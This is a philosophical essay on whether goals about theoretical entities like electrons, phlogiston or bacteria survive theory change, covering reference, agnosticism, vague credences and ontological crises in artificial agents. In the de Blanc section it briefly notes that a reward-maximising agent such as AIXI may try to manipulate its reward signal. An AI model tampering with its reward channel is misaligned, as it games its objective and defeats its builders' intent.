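A goal about electrons is stable only if "electron" keeps referring to the same things when physicists revise their theories. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought it doesn't. On Putnam's reading, Feyerabend in effect treated the theoretical description of an electron as a definition. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom would then have been about nothing, because nothing exactly fits his description of an electron. An agent that had learned physics from Bohr and wanted to keep an electron in a trap would have wanted something impossible.

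Putnam and Saul Kripke denied that scientific terms are synonymous with descriptions. On the causal theory of reference, people can introduce a word for whatever causes certain effects, and later speakers can use it for the same thing even if they describe it very differently. Putnam added the Principle of Benefit of the Doubt, which says that if speakers pick something out by a slightly mistaken description, we should assume they would accept a reasonable correction. There are particles with the charge and mass that Bohr expected, and their flow is the electric current in a wire, so Bohr was referring to those particles. He evidently thought so too, since he kept using the word "electron" without comment when he worked on quantum mechanics.

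If the causal theory of reference is right, the agent's goal was always about electrons, not about its earlier predictions, most of which may have been wrong. Quantum mechanics only corrected the agent's beliefs about electrons. An agnostic can accept this too, because she can say that "electron" refers to whatever plays the right causal role, if anything does. The causal theory therefore explains what the goal is about and why that stays the same when theories change, but it gives no reason for high credence that electrons exist.

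The causal theory of reference works less well without the descriptions it was supposed to replace. The battery and the wiring also help to cause a meter's reading, and nobody thinks that "electron" refers to the battery. To exclude the battery, we have to describe the kind of cause we mean. And if "whatever causes these phenomena" were enough to fix reference, hardly any theoretical term would fail to refer, since most phenomena have causes. But Putnam held that "phlogiston" and "ether" refer to nothing, and that it would be unreasonable charity to say otherwise.

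However, his reason for wanting some charity is a little suspicious. He worried that if past scientific terms kept turning out to refer to nothing, people would have to conclude that present ones refer to nothing either. He thought a theory of reference should block this argument, and he favoured his principle partly because it does. That may not reassure someone who wonders whether her goal is about anything real.

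### Successful theories that turned out false

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued that the history of science supports the worry. He listed theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms we now think referred to nothing. His examples include theories of the crystalline spheres in ancient astronomy, the humours in medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether. The evidence for the ether seemed strong. Fresnel's theory that light is a wave in the ether implied that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, and the spot did appear. James Clerk Maxwell thought that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

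Laudan also found unsuccessful theories whose terms did refer, so neither success nor reference guarantees the other. Eighteenth-century chemists had so little success with atomic theory that most abandoned it, and geologists had little success for some thirty years with Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents.

Laudan's list can be read modestly, as a set of counterexamples to the claim that only truth could explain success. A few good cases are then enough to show that an agent shouldn't be certain that electrons exist just because its instruments work, though they don't show that there are no electrons. If we instead treat the list as a sample from which to infer the failure rate of present theories, the inference has the same base-rate problem as the miracle argument.

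In 2006, Kyle Stanford argued from the same history that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported just as well as the ones they accepted, and that later scientists often adopted these unconceived alternatives. This gives the bad-lot objection some historical support. It also makes utilities hard to assign, because an agent can set aside a credence of 0.1 for "some theory I haven't thought of" but can hardly say how much it would like the outcomes that such a theory describes.

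Selective realists reply that past theories succeeded because of the parts that were right. Philip Kitcher distinguished the "working posits" of a theory, which contribute to its success, from "idle parts". Stathis Psillos argued that the laws and mechanisms behind past successes have survived into present science. Structural realists trust what a theory implies about the relations between unobservable things but not about their nature. Laudan had anticipated some of this, arguing that if only some terms of a successful theory refer, realists lose their reason for requiring the next theory to preserve the reference of all the earlier theory's central terms.

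Another common objection is that selective realists identify the working parts of a theory with hindsight, by checking which parts survived. Even if they can answer this, an agent that has to act now needs to know in advance whether the thing it values will survive. Electrons seem likely to, because they are involved in so much that people can predict and manipulate. Structural realism is less helpful, because if future physicists keep the equations but conclude that there are no individual electrons, the equations won't satisfy someone who wanted an electron in a trap.

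### An agent built to preserve phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists held that metals and combustible things contain phlogiston and give it off when they rust or burn. Suppose engineers who believe this build an agent to keep an iron bar from losing its phlogiston. The agent keeps the bar dry and away from the air, and the bar stays bright. Then the agent learns from modern chemistry that rusting iron takes up oxygen and gives off no phlogiston.

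What the agent should now do depends on what its goal was about. In the table, each row gives one answer.

| What the agent wants to keep | The bar stays bright | The bar rusts |
|---|---|---|
| In the bar: a substance that metals give off when they rust | 0 | 0 |
| In the bar: whatever makes iron rust, namely oxygen | 0 | 10 |
| In the iron atoms: the electrons they give up to oxygen | 10 | 0 |
| The bar's brightness | 10 | 0 |

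The first row fits Putnam's verdict that "phlogiston" doesn't refer. Whether this agent loses interest in the bar depends on its credences. Let p be its remaining credence that the old theory is true, and suppose that guarding the bar lowers utility by 2 and that an unguarded bar is sure to rust. If there is no phlogiston, nothing the agent does can save or lose any, so only the possibility that there is some gives it a reason to guard the bar. Guarding has an expected utility of 10p − 2, and neglecting the bar has 0. The agent stops guarding when p falls below 0.2. If guarding didn't lower utility, the agent would continue even at a credence of one in a million, and its behavior would give no sign that it had learned anything.

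The second row shows what can go wrong if a value refers to whatever causes the phenomena. Oxygen causes rusting and burning, but an agent that wanted as much oxygen as possible in the bar would let it rust. The third row gives a more charitable translation. When iron rusts, its atoms give up electrons to oxygen, so these electrons do something like what phlogiston was supposed to do. An agent that accepts this translation will behave as it did before. But electrons also do many things that phlogiston was never supposed to do, and the agent may not see why it should care about electrons.

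Causal reference works better for a related goal. In 1774 Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned brightly, and he called it "dephlogisticated air". An agent instructed to keep a supply of dephlogisticated air can learn that the gas is oxygen, because Priestley had a sample to point to.

The agent in the last row values only observable things, so it doesn't face the problem. Not every observable-only value has this advantage. If the agent wanted everything observable to be consistent with there being phlogiston in the bar, evidence against phlogiston theory would be bad news for it too.

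Putnam's principle depends on what speakers would accept as a reasonable correction, so the obvious step is to ask the engineers whether they would accept one. They may answer that they only wanted iron that doesn't rust. Researchers have also proposed algorithms that translate a utility function from one model of the world to another, but a close match between two models doesn't by itself show that anyone cares about the thing that matches.

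Sometimes there are two good matches. On the caloric theory, heat is a weightless fluid that flows from hot things to cold ones and is never created or destroyed. An agent built to preserve the caloric in an insulated container could take its goal to concern either of two modern quantities, energy and entropy. (Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can observe.)

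| Process in an insulated container | Caloric, on the old theory | Energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot and cold water mix | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |
| A gas slowly pushes out a piston | Stays the same | Falls | Stays the same |

Energy behaves the way caloric was supposed to when the water mixes, and entropy does when the gas expands. A selective realist can say that the caloric theory was partly right in both cases. But an agent that cares about energy has to stop the piston, while one that cares about entropy can let it move. The agent can calculate both, but its builders had heard of neither, so their instruction doesn't settle which one it should preserve.

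## Acting while agnostic about what one values

None of the realist arguments requires anyone to believe in electrons, so a person who wants an electron to stay in its trap may have to decide what to do while agnostic about whether it exists. Some philosophers doubt that she can stay agnostic once she acts. Mitchell (1988), in *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism*, argued that someone who uses a scientific theory exactly as a believer would is a believer too, even if she denies it.

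### Mitchell's two doctors

A man called Jones goes to the doctor with a sore throat and a temperature. He might have diphtheria, which calls for an injection and a hospital bed, or strep throat, which usually calls for a few days' rest. The doctor takes a swab, grows a culture from it on agar jelly and looks at the culture through a microscope the next day. Jones could see either of two identical twins. Sal Rite believes in bacteria. Anne Varfass talks about bacteria as any doctor would, but is agnostic about whether there are any. (Their names are anagrams of "realist" and "van Fraassen", and Mitchell asks readers to overlook his mistakes about the medicine.)

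Both twins see oval blobs with dark shadows and take the blobs as a sign of which treatment will work. They order the same tests, prescribe the same drugs and respond the same way to new research. Jones will do equally well with either twin, and unless they discuss philosophy he may never notice a difference.

Mitchell concluded that Anne's agnosticism is "idle". He proposed that if someone behaves the same way towards two kinds of entities, she can't believe in one kind and be agnostic about the other. He counted what people do as behaviour, but not what they say. Anne relies on bacteria just as she relies on her thermometer, so by this standard she believes in both.

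One might prefer to take Anne's word for what she believes. Mitchell objected that we also need the word "agnostic" for people who don't trust a theory enough to use it, or who use it but take precautions in case it is wrong. He also imagined Anne's mirror image, a doctor who claims to believe in unobservable things but to be agnostic about observable ones. If the two doctors differ only in what they say, we can't tell whether the mirror image has a peculiar view or just uses "I believe" to mean what Anne means by "I am agnostic". Mitchell admitted that his argument would not persuade a realist about belief, who thinks that people have beliefs whether or not anyone else could detect them. A constructive empiricist can be such a realist, since she can read claims about Anne's mind as literally as claims about bacteria.

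Mitchell allowed some exceptions. He would behave the same way whether he believed there was a bomb in the room or was agnostic about it, which he attributed to how disastrous a bomb would be. But the bomb doesn't seem to be a special case. Leaving the room is worthwhile at any credence above some small threshold, so people with very different credences will all leave. Most decisions have such a threshold, and two people on the same side of it will act alike. Mitchell added in a note that what someone believes also depends on what she would do in situations that never arise. So to show that Anne's agnosticism isn't idle, we need a possible situation in which the twins would choose differently.

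Mitchell offers realists little support, because he agreed with van Fraassen that the only evidence for a theory is what it says about observable things. He wanted to respect this by changing the account of truth rather than the account of belief. He sketched a view known as semantic anti-realism, on which a sentence's truth conditions go no further than people's ability to recognise it as true or false. Anne can then believe in bacteria, because the belief commits her to nothing beyond observable phenomena. On this view, if the Big Bang destroyed all traces of whatever came before it, sentences about earlier events are neither true nor false. Two theories that agree about everything observable are true under the same conditions, so a scientist can believe both, even if they appear to contradict each other.

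Anyone who accepts this gives up the literal construal, and therefore literal values too. Mitchell left open whether truth should depend on the experiments people actually perform or on those they could perform. The same choice arose between reducing a goal to actual needle movements and reducing it to possible tests.

### Using a theory without believing it

Other philosophers have denied that one can accept a theory, in van Fraassen's sense, without believing it. Paul Horwich argued for this in 1991 from a functionalist view of belief, which identifies a belief by the role it plays in a person's thought and behaviour. If accepting a theory plays the same role as believing it, the two are the same state. Dellsén points out in *Reconstructed Empiricism* that this would be a problem for both sides, because constructive empiricism would be incoherent and realism would be true by definition,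 which most realists presumably didn't intend.

Dellsén avoids the collapse with definitions from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. According to Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one thinks about it, and to accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise in a given context. A defence lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent while feeling sure that he is guilty. She can also adopt this policy simply by deciding to, whereas few people can make themselves feel that something is true.

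These definitions save the distinction but cause a new problem for van Fraassen. Dellsén imagines Alyssa, a biologist who uses the theory of natural selection in all her scientific work but whose religion prevents her from believing any of it. She accepts the theory without believing even that it is empirically adequate, so acceptance doesn't have to involve the belief van Fraassen said it does. Dellsén therefore turns van Fraassen's claim into a norm, which he calls "reconstructed empiricism". It says that scientists should accept a theory only if the evidence supports its empirical adequacy, and that no stronger requirement links acceptance to evidence. Realists, as he redefines them, hold that scientists should accept a theory only if the evidence supports its truth.

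On this view Anne can be a good doctor and an agnostic about bacteria, because treating patients requires only a policy of relying on claims about bacteria in diagnosis. It is less clear what she should do if she cares about bacteria for their own sake. Cohen's policies apply in particular contexts, and a policy for diagnosis doesn't settle whether she should make sacrifices for bacteria. If Anne extended the policy to that decision, she would act as though she were sure that bacteria exist, though she only has evidence that things look as they would if bacteria existed. To make the decision, she seems to need a degree of belief that bacteria exist, which acceptance can't give her.

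### Why the doctors agree

The twins agree about Jones's treatment because they both want him to get better, and his recovery is observable. To see why this matters, let P(M | a) be an agent's credence that the world will be M if it performs act a. The expected utility of a, with the sum taken over all worlds M, is

EU(a) = Σ P(M | a) · U(M)

An agent with observable-only values gives the same utility to every world with the same observable part e, so U(M) = V(e) for all of them. We can therefore add up the probabilities of these worlds before multiplying by their utility. The total is P(e | a), the agent's credence that the observable part of the world will be e. Summing over all observable parts e, we get

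EU(a) = Σ P(e | a) · V(e)

The agent may still use a theory about unobservable things to work out P(e | a), but once it has that number, its decision doesn't depend on how it divides its credence among worlds that look alike.

The twins divide theirs very differently. *Why Most of Us Should Be Scientific Realists* (Forrest 1994) describes van Fraassen's agnostic as someone who doesn't decide between a theory and its "as-if variant", on which the theory is incorrect but all observations are as if it were correct. Suppose for now that Anne's agnosticism amounts to a credence of 0.4 that the theory of bacteria is true.

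| | The theory is true | Its as-if variant is true | Neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the treatment cures Jones | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Sal's credence | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anne's credence | 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Each twin has a credence of 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.9455 that the treatment will cure Jones. Anne's credence would be the same even if she had no definite opinion on how to divide the 0.99 between the theory and its as-if variant.

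Now suppose that both twins come to care about the lives of bacteria. Jones has a mild case of strep throat, and an antibiotic would help him recover a day sooner. The twins agree that the extra day is worth 5 and that killing the bacteria, if there are any, is as bad as losing 8. They also agree that there are bacteria only if the theory is true. For Sal, the expected utility of prescribing the drug is 5 − 0.98 × 8 = −2.84, so she doesn't prescribe it. For Anne it is 5 − 0.4 × 8 = 1.8, so she does. Anne's agnosticism now affects what she does, so it isn't idle any more, even by Mitchell's behavioural standard.

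Mitchell might reply that the decision falls outside medical science. He dismissed one behavioural difference between agnostics and believers on those grounds, namely that agnostics may be keener to apply to Princeton's philosophy department. But he thought such an application shows only what the applicant believes about her own attitudes, whereas Anne's prescription depends on how likely she thinks the drug is to kill something.

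### When the agnostic makes different predictions

The twins' agreement about Jones depends on their having the same P(e | a). But agnostics and believers don't always have the same expectations, because one can't safely combine theories that one believes to be merely empirically adequate. Suppose that according to one theory, a certain tank contains an unobservable fluid, and according to another, any tank containing this fluid cracks at ten degrees below zero. Suppose also that there is no such fluid. Each theory can fit all observable phenomena by itself, since the first implies nothing observable without the second, and the second implies nothing about which tanks contain the fluid. Together they falsely imply that the tank will crack at ten degrees below zero.

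Van Fraassen answered that scientists combine theories to test the combination, and needn't believe that it is empirically adequate until they have tested it. The philosopher Curtis Forbes objected that this doesn't fit applied science. *Is constructive empiricism systematic?* (2018), a post on a philosophy blog, presents his main example, climate policy. Predictions about global warming combine theories of the atmosphere, emissions and solar radiation. People want to act on these predictions to keep the worst ones from coming true, rather than test them by burning fossil fuels at the present rate for another fifty years. Acting on them apparently requires believing the combination before it has been tested.

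The post replies that the combined theory has already passed many tests, such as correctly predicting retreating glaciers and rising seas, and that governments would be unwise to rely on a combination that hadn't passed any. It also mentions André Kukla's version of constructive empiricism, on which accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate in combination with the other theories one accepts. It adds that realists have a similar problem if they believe only that theories are approximately true, because two approximately true theories can jointly imply a badly wrong prediction.

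These replies work reasonably well for the climate, but they don't remove the difference in the case of the tank. If a frost is coming and nobody has tested the two theories together, an owner who believes both will expect the tank to crack and will bring it indoors. An owner who believes only that each theory is adequate by itself has less reason to move it. Both owners care only about the tank, which they can see, but they may still act differently. So agnosticism about unobservable things can matter even to someone who values only observable things, but only by changing what she expects to observe.

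### Agnosticism as a range of credences

Van Fraassen would not want to give Anne a credence of 0.4. Drawing on earlier work by Isaac Levi, Richard Jeffrey and Patrick Suppes, he represents a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a definite number to every proposition. A person's credence in a proposition is vague when these functions assign it different numbers. For example, if rain seems more likely than not to someone, her credence in rain covers the range from 0.5 to 1.

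McKaughan and Drake (2012), in *Representing Vague Opinion*, think that a range of credences improves on a single number but still misrepresents vague opinion. They imagine a salmon fisherman who says that he is about three times as likely as not to catch a king salmon of over 80 pounds tomorrow. His "about" might mean a range from 0.6 to 0.9. But he probably finds 0.75 more plausible than 0.6, and the range treats them alike. The range also includes 0.6 and excludes 0.59, which is a sharper boundary than he meant to draw.

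In 1989 van Fraassen proposed that to be agnostic about a proposition is to have a vague credence in it, with a range that starts at zero. For a scientific theory, the upper limit cannot exceed one's credence that the theory is empirically adequate, because every true theory is empirically adequate. The journal *Analysis* published three papers on the proposal in 1998. In *Agnosticism meets Bayesianism*, Hájek (1998) disputed that this describes all agnostics. In *Bayesian agnosticism and constructive empiricism*, Monton (1998) also found the proposal inadequate, but he defended constructive empiricism against a related objection from Mark Kaplan. Van Fraassen replied in *The Agnostic Subtly Probabilified*, where he distinguished scientific agnostics from scientific gnostics.

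The lower limit causes trouble when an agnostic learns something. According to the standard Bayesian rule, known as conditionalization, one's new credence in a hypothesis should be one's old credence in it given the new evidence. Suppose the evidence is L times as likely if some hidden entity exists as it is otherwise. A credence of p that the entity exists then becomes

Lp / (Lp + 1 − p)

If p is 0, the result is 0 however large L is. If someone's credence ranges from 0 to 0.8, evidence with L = 4 changes the range to 0 to about 0.94, and no amount of further evidence will raise the lower end. Excluding zero but keeping every number just above it doesn't help, because after any given piece of evidence some of the resulting credences will still be arbitrarily close to zero. For similar reasons, Rinard (2013) argued in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that credence spread over everything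 from 0 to 1 can make it impossible to learn by induction.

Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, called agnosticism of this kind dogmatic. He doesn't believe in God, but he says he might change his mind if a booming voice came from above and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, appeared in the sky. An agnostic whose range starts at zero could never become confident that God exists, whatever she saw. The obvious remedy is to start the range slightly higher. If the lower limit is 0.01, two pieces of evidence, each with L = 4, raise it to about 0.14. However, this remedy requires a reason for choosing 0.01 rather than 0.001.

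Van Fraassen has another way out, since he doesn't think that people must always conditionalize. In *Conditionalization, A New Argument For* (1999), he holds that it is the right procedure only under special conditions, which he calls "hardly universal". Unfortunately for the agnostic, his example of a situation that meets these conditions is scientific experimentation, and most of the evidence for electrons comes from experiments.

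Giving up vague credences wouldn't solve the whole problem either. A theory and its as-if variant give the same probability to every observation, so no observation changes the ratio between one's credences in them. Suppose Anne starts with a credence of 0.4 in the theory of bacteria and 0.59 in its as-if variant. If she later becomes certain that everything observable fits the theory, her credence that it is true rises only to 0.4/0.99, or about 0.404. Evidence can raise her credence in bacteria only by lowering her credence in hypotheses that predict something different, and she began with a total credence of only 0.01 in those.

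### Protecting something that may not exist

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of utility to protect a hidden entity. Protection gains 10 units if the entity exists and none if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. (People who are unsure whether an animal is sentient face similar choices.) If the agent's credence that the entity exists is p, the expected utility of protecting it is 10p − 1, so an agent with a single credence should protect it if p is above 0.1. If the agent's credence ranges from 0 to 0.8, the expected utility of protection ranges from −1 to 7. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and these rules lead to different choices here.

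| Rule | How it applies here | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive: one may choose any act that is best on at least one credence in the range | Protecting is best above 0.1, doing nothing is best below 0.1 | Either is fine |
| Maximin: choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest | −1 for protecting, 0 for doing nothing | Do nothing |
| Midpoint: act as if one's credence were at the middle of the range | At 0.4, 3 for protecting and 0 for doing nothing | Protect |

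Duncan discusses two further rules. Under minimax regret, the agent chooses the act that minimises the most expected utility it could lose by not having chosen the other. This maximum loss is 1 if the agent protects the entity and 7 if it doesn't, so it should protect the entity. Under the optimism-pessimism rule, the agent compares the acts by a weighted average of their best and worst expected utilities. It should then protect the entity as long as the best case gets more than an eighth of the weight.

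Each rule has awkward results in other cases. Duncan describes a choice between a lottery ticket that pays $3,000, with an unknown chance between 0 and 2/3, and one that pays $5,997, with an unknown chance between 1/3 and 1. Almost anybody would take the $5,997 ticket, but the permissive rule also permits taking the $3,000 ticket, because it would be worth a dollar more if the chances were 2/3 and 1/3. Maximin seems unreasonably cautious when one lottery pays $100 or $200 and another pays $99 or $10,000, since it favours the first only because its worst payoff is a dollar higher. According to Duncan, John Rawls thought it reasonable to rely on maximin only under certain conditions, one of which is that the alternatives could turn out intolerably badly, and a loss of 1 is hardly intolerable.

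The effect of a lower limit of zero on an agent with literal values also depends on the rule. Under maximin, the agent will never protect the entity, because the worst case for protection is always −1, whatever the evidence and even if the gain rose from 10 to ten million. Under the permissive rule, even strong evidence can't make protection obligatory, because doing nothing remains best at a credence of zero. Under the midpoint rule, evidence can make a difference, but the midpoint of a range that starts at zero can't be higher than 0.5. If protection required giving up 6, it would be worthwhile only at credences above 0.6, so this agent would never provide it.

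Hájek (2000) used this feature of vague credence against Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, makes it rational to believe in God. *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager* suggests treating a person's vague opinion as many sharp ones, some of which assign zero probability to God's existence. Pascal's argument doesn't work on those, so the person isn't obliged to believe. Some people will welcome this as a defence against anyone who demands sacrifices for something enormously important and completely hidden, but it also protects the agnostic from good arguments. Duncan asks whether it could be rational to refuse to pay a penny for a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

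### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers conclude from these difficulties that rational people don't have vague credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that there is no acceptable account of how vague credences should guide action, though he admits that they seem natural in some cases. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it would be odd to have a precise credence that toothpaste will come out next.

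His argument uses two bets on some proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. The bookmaker offers bet A and then immediately offers bet B. The person knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money, and won't change her mind about H in between.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

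Someone with a single credence in H will take bet A if her credence is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, so she will take at least one. But if her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the permissive rule allows her to refuse each bet when it is offered. She may then end up with nothing when she could have had $5 for certain. Elga thinks it obvious that a perfectly rational person wouldn't refuse both bets.

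Levi, one of the main defenders of vague credences, accepted this consequence of his rule. He thought that someone with no definite opinion has no duty to choose as though she had the same opinion both times. Teddy Seidenfeld, another defender, had heard that General Marshall defined a coward as someone who refuses both sides of a bet. He remarked that "cowards may be rational". Elga says he has no further argument against people who find this plausible, and just invites them to imagine the case vividly.

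The midpoint rule avoids the problem, because a person who follows it bets as if she had a single credence. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a vague one. With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, she would pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if toothpaste comes out next. If her evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it also seems too thin to support a price of exactly $45.

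Refusing bet A might also affect what she should do about bet B. Perhaps refusing it narrows her credence to the part of the range above 0.6. But then putting on a raincoat could make somebody more confident of rain, though she has learned nothing about the weather. Or perhaps she should plan to take bet B and stick to the plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. She stands to win or lose the same amounts on bet B whether she has refused bet A or never heard of it. He doesn't see how rationality could require her to take bet B in only one of these situations.

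Maximin handles these two bets well if the person looks ahead. Considered separately, each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in her range, so she would refuse both. But if she already holds bet A, she would take bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5, whereas bet A alone has an expected value as low as −$5. Knowing this at the start, she sees that taking bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she takes both. She also treats Sally's two situations alike, since she would refuse bet B in either. However, under maximin, an agnostic whose range starts at zero never protects anything hidden.

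### Bets that nobody can settle

Elga's bets are about rain, so they can be settled by the next evening. Suppose instead that H is the claim that the electron has left the trap, and that nothing observable will ever show whether H is true. A bookmaker can't pay out on H itself. He can pay out on a needle reading or a referee's verdict, but then the bet is on the reading or the verdict. Mitchell considered whether agnostics might be more willing than believers to bet that their favourite theories will be refuted within a certain time. He saw no reason to expect this, and the bet wouldn't reveal much about electrons anyway, because the refutation of a theory is an observable event.

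If nobody can ever settle H, Elga's pair of bets no longer tests vague credences. Someone who takes just one bet will never win or lose anything. Someone who takes both is owed $5 whether or not H is true, and an honest bookmaker can pay it without knowing anything about the electron. Taking both bets is therefore best at every credence in the range, so even the permissive rule requires it.

People with literal values can also gamble for things other than money. Protecting the hidden entity was already such a bet, since it was worth 10 if the entity existed, although nobody would ever know. Elga's problem then comes back. Suppose nobody can observe whether a certain field points up or down, and an agent wants as many hidden particles as possible to survive. Machine A destroys ten particles if the field points up and saves fifteen if it points down, and machine B does the opposite. Running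 both saves a net five particles whichever way the field points. The permissive rule allows an agent whose credence that the field points up ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 to leave both machines off, and so to lose five particles it could certainly have saved. An agent with observable-only values doesn't have this problem, since it has no reason to care about either machine as long as they have no observable effects.

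If Elga is right, the agent that cares about the particles should have a single credence about the field, but he doesn't claim that only one credence would be rational. With a credence of 0.3 it would run only machine A, and with 0.7 only machine B. One of these choices would destroy ten particles, and nobody would ever find out which.

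## Formal agents and what their utility functions range over, 2008 to 2026

Whoever builds an artificial agent has to decide what its utility function ranges over. The function could assign numbers to the agent's observations, to the states of a model inside the agent, or to complete ways the universe might be. Since 2008, several AI researchers have proposed answers, each of which allows some of the four kinds of value and excludes others.

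### The photon and the ship

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined sending a photon towards a void between galaxy clusters. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be too far away for the sender, or anyone who could report back to her, ever to interact with it again. Yudkowsky thought it would be silly to conclude that the photon then disappears, because this would violate the conservation of energy, and a theory in which it happened would need an extra law.

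He argued that adding laws to a theory makes it less probable, but adding photons doesn't. In Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction, a hypothesis is a computer program, and each additional bit of code halves its prior probability. Additional galaxies or photons need more memory to simulate but no more code. If the law that distant photons vanish took 10 bits to write, a theory with that law would start out about a thousand times less probable than the same theory without it.

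Yudkowsky called the distant photon an "implied invisible". People believe certain equations because many tests support them, and those equations imply that the photon still exists, so nobody has to believe in it as a separate fact. Someone who believes, for no reason, that the photon hit a speck of dust on its way out believes in an "additional invisible". Yudkowsky thought people should leave such things at their prior probability.

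The belief can affect what people do. Yudkowsky replaced the photon with a ship of colonists who travel so far that they can never send a message back. Suppose launching the ship lowers the sender's utility by 1, she values the colonists' future lives at 10, and her credence that they will go on existing is 0.9. The expected utility of launching is then 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. If she were sure the ship would vanish at the horizon, it would be −1. For a sender with input-only values, who cares only about what she will sense, the expected utility is −1 whatever she believes about the ship. (She might enjoy thinking about the colonists, but she would enjoy it just as much if they had vanished.) So anyone who thinks the colony could be worth some sacrifice has a reason to reject input-only values.

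Yudkowsky's example of the ship and the photon is not a reason to reject constructive empiricism, because van Fraassen would treat the two differently. The colonists on the ship are observable, since anyone who was with them could see them, and they will see one another. So if they don't vanish, a theory that says they do can't be empirically adequate. The photon is unobservable, at least if van Fraassen is right that people see illuminated things and never light itself. Two worlds can be the same in everything observable and still differ in whether a lone photon continues through empty space. An agnostic about unobservables can therefore suspend judgment about the photon, be as confident as Yudkowsky about the colonists, and launch the ship. She can also value only observable things, provided that what she wants for the colonists is observable, which is less clear for their happiness than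 for their survival.

Yudkowsky's argument works well against someone who believes that the photon vanishes. It is weaker against someone with no opinion, because it supports belief in the photon only to the degree that one believes the equations are true, and an agnostic is confident only that they are empirically adequate. But a preference for short programs might help Anne, the agnostic doctor, whose observations could never favour the theory of bacteria over its as-if variant. If the as-if variant takes more code to state, a simplicity-based prior would make the theory more probable than the variant before she observed anything. Van Fraassen would presumably doubt that simplicity is a sign of truth, as he doubted that explanatory power is.

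A verificationist would say that there is nothing to be agnostic about. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that beliefs are meaningless if they don't constrain what one expects to experience. It answers Yudkowsky's essay point by point and calls the idea of the photon "actually existing" meaningless. It also argues that "these equations describe the universe" is a more complicated belief than "these equations describe my expectations". The belief about expectations claims less, but it isn't obviously simpler, because a program that computes someone's expectations may have to simulate the universe first and then pick out the part that person observes.

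On this view, a value about the photon is a reduced value, and it has no content once the photon can no longer affect anyone's expectations. The ship is a harder case because, if the meaning of "the colonists are alive" depends only on the sender's expectations, the sentence will eventually mean nothing to her, even though the colonists can easily verify it. Schlick held that positivists could provide for their children after their own deaths, so he would presumably have accepted that she could provide for the colonists too.

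### De Blanc's translation between models

Yudkowsky's sender can still describe what she wants in the terms of her physics. An artificial agent might lose the terms that define its goals when it revises its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. Suppose programmers tell an agent to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms in a classical model. If the agent then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

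An agent whose values depend only on its inputs avoids the crisis, because the set of possible observation sequences stays the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, which tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. He found this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about how it changes the environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

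De Blanc instead translated the utility function from the old model to the new one. He considered models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent performs an action x, the model moves to a new hidden state with certain probabilities, and that state produces a sensor reading with certain probabilities. Let the matrix Tˣ contain the probabilities of moving between states and the matrix A the probabilities of the readings, with a subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. De Blanc looked for a map φ that assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over old states t. The new utility function is the old one composed with this map:

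U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t)

To find φ, he also used a map ψ from old states to new ones. (He wrote it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) The two maps should allow each model to simulate the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, perform action x there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts, and the sensor readings should agree too:

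ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

The same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc's program adjusted both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

De Blanc tested it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The program found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and the table uses the best one from ten runs. The last column, which isn't in de Blanc's paper, applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand on the third of the four squares.

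| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still does, as one would hope. The agent in the last column now prefers square 4, although it arguably should prefer the third square from the left. Old squares 2 and 3 look the same to the agent, but the method can still distinguish them because moving right from square 3 leads to the right end of the corridor, while moving right from square 2 leads to another middle square.

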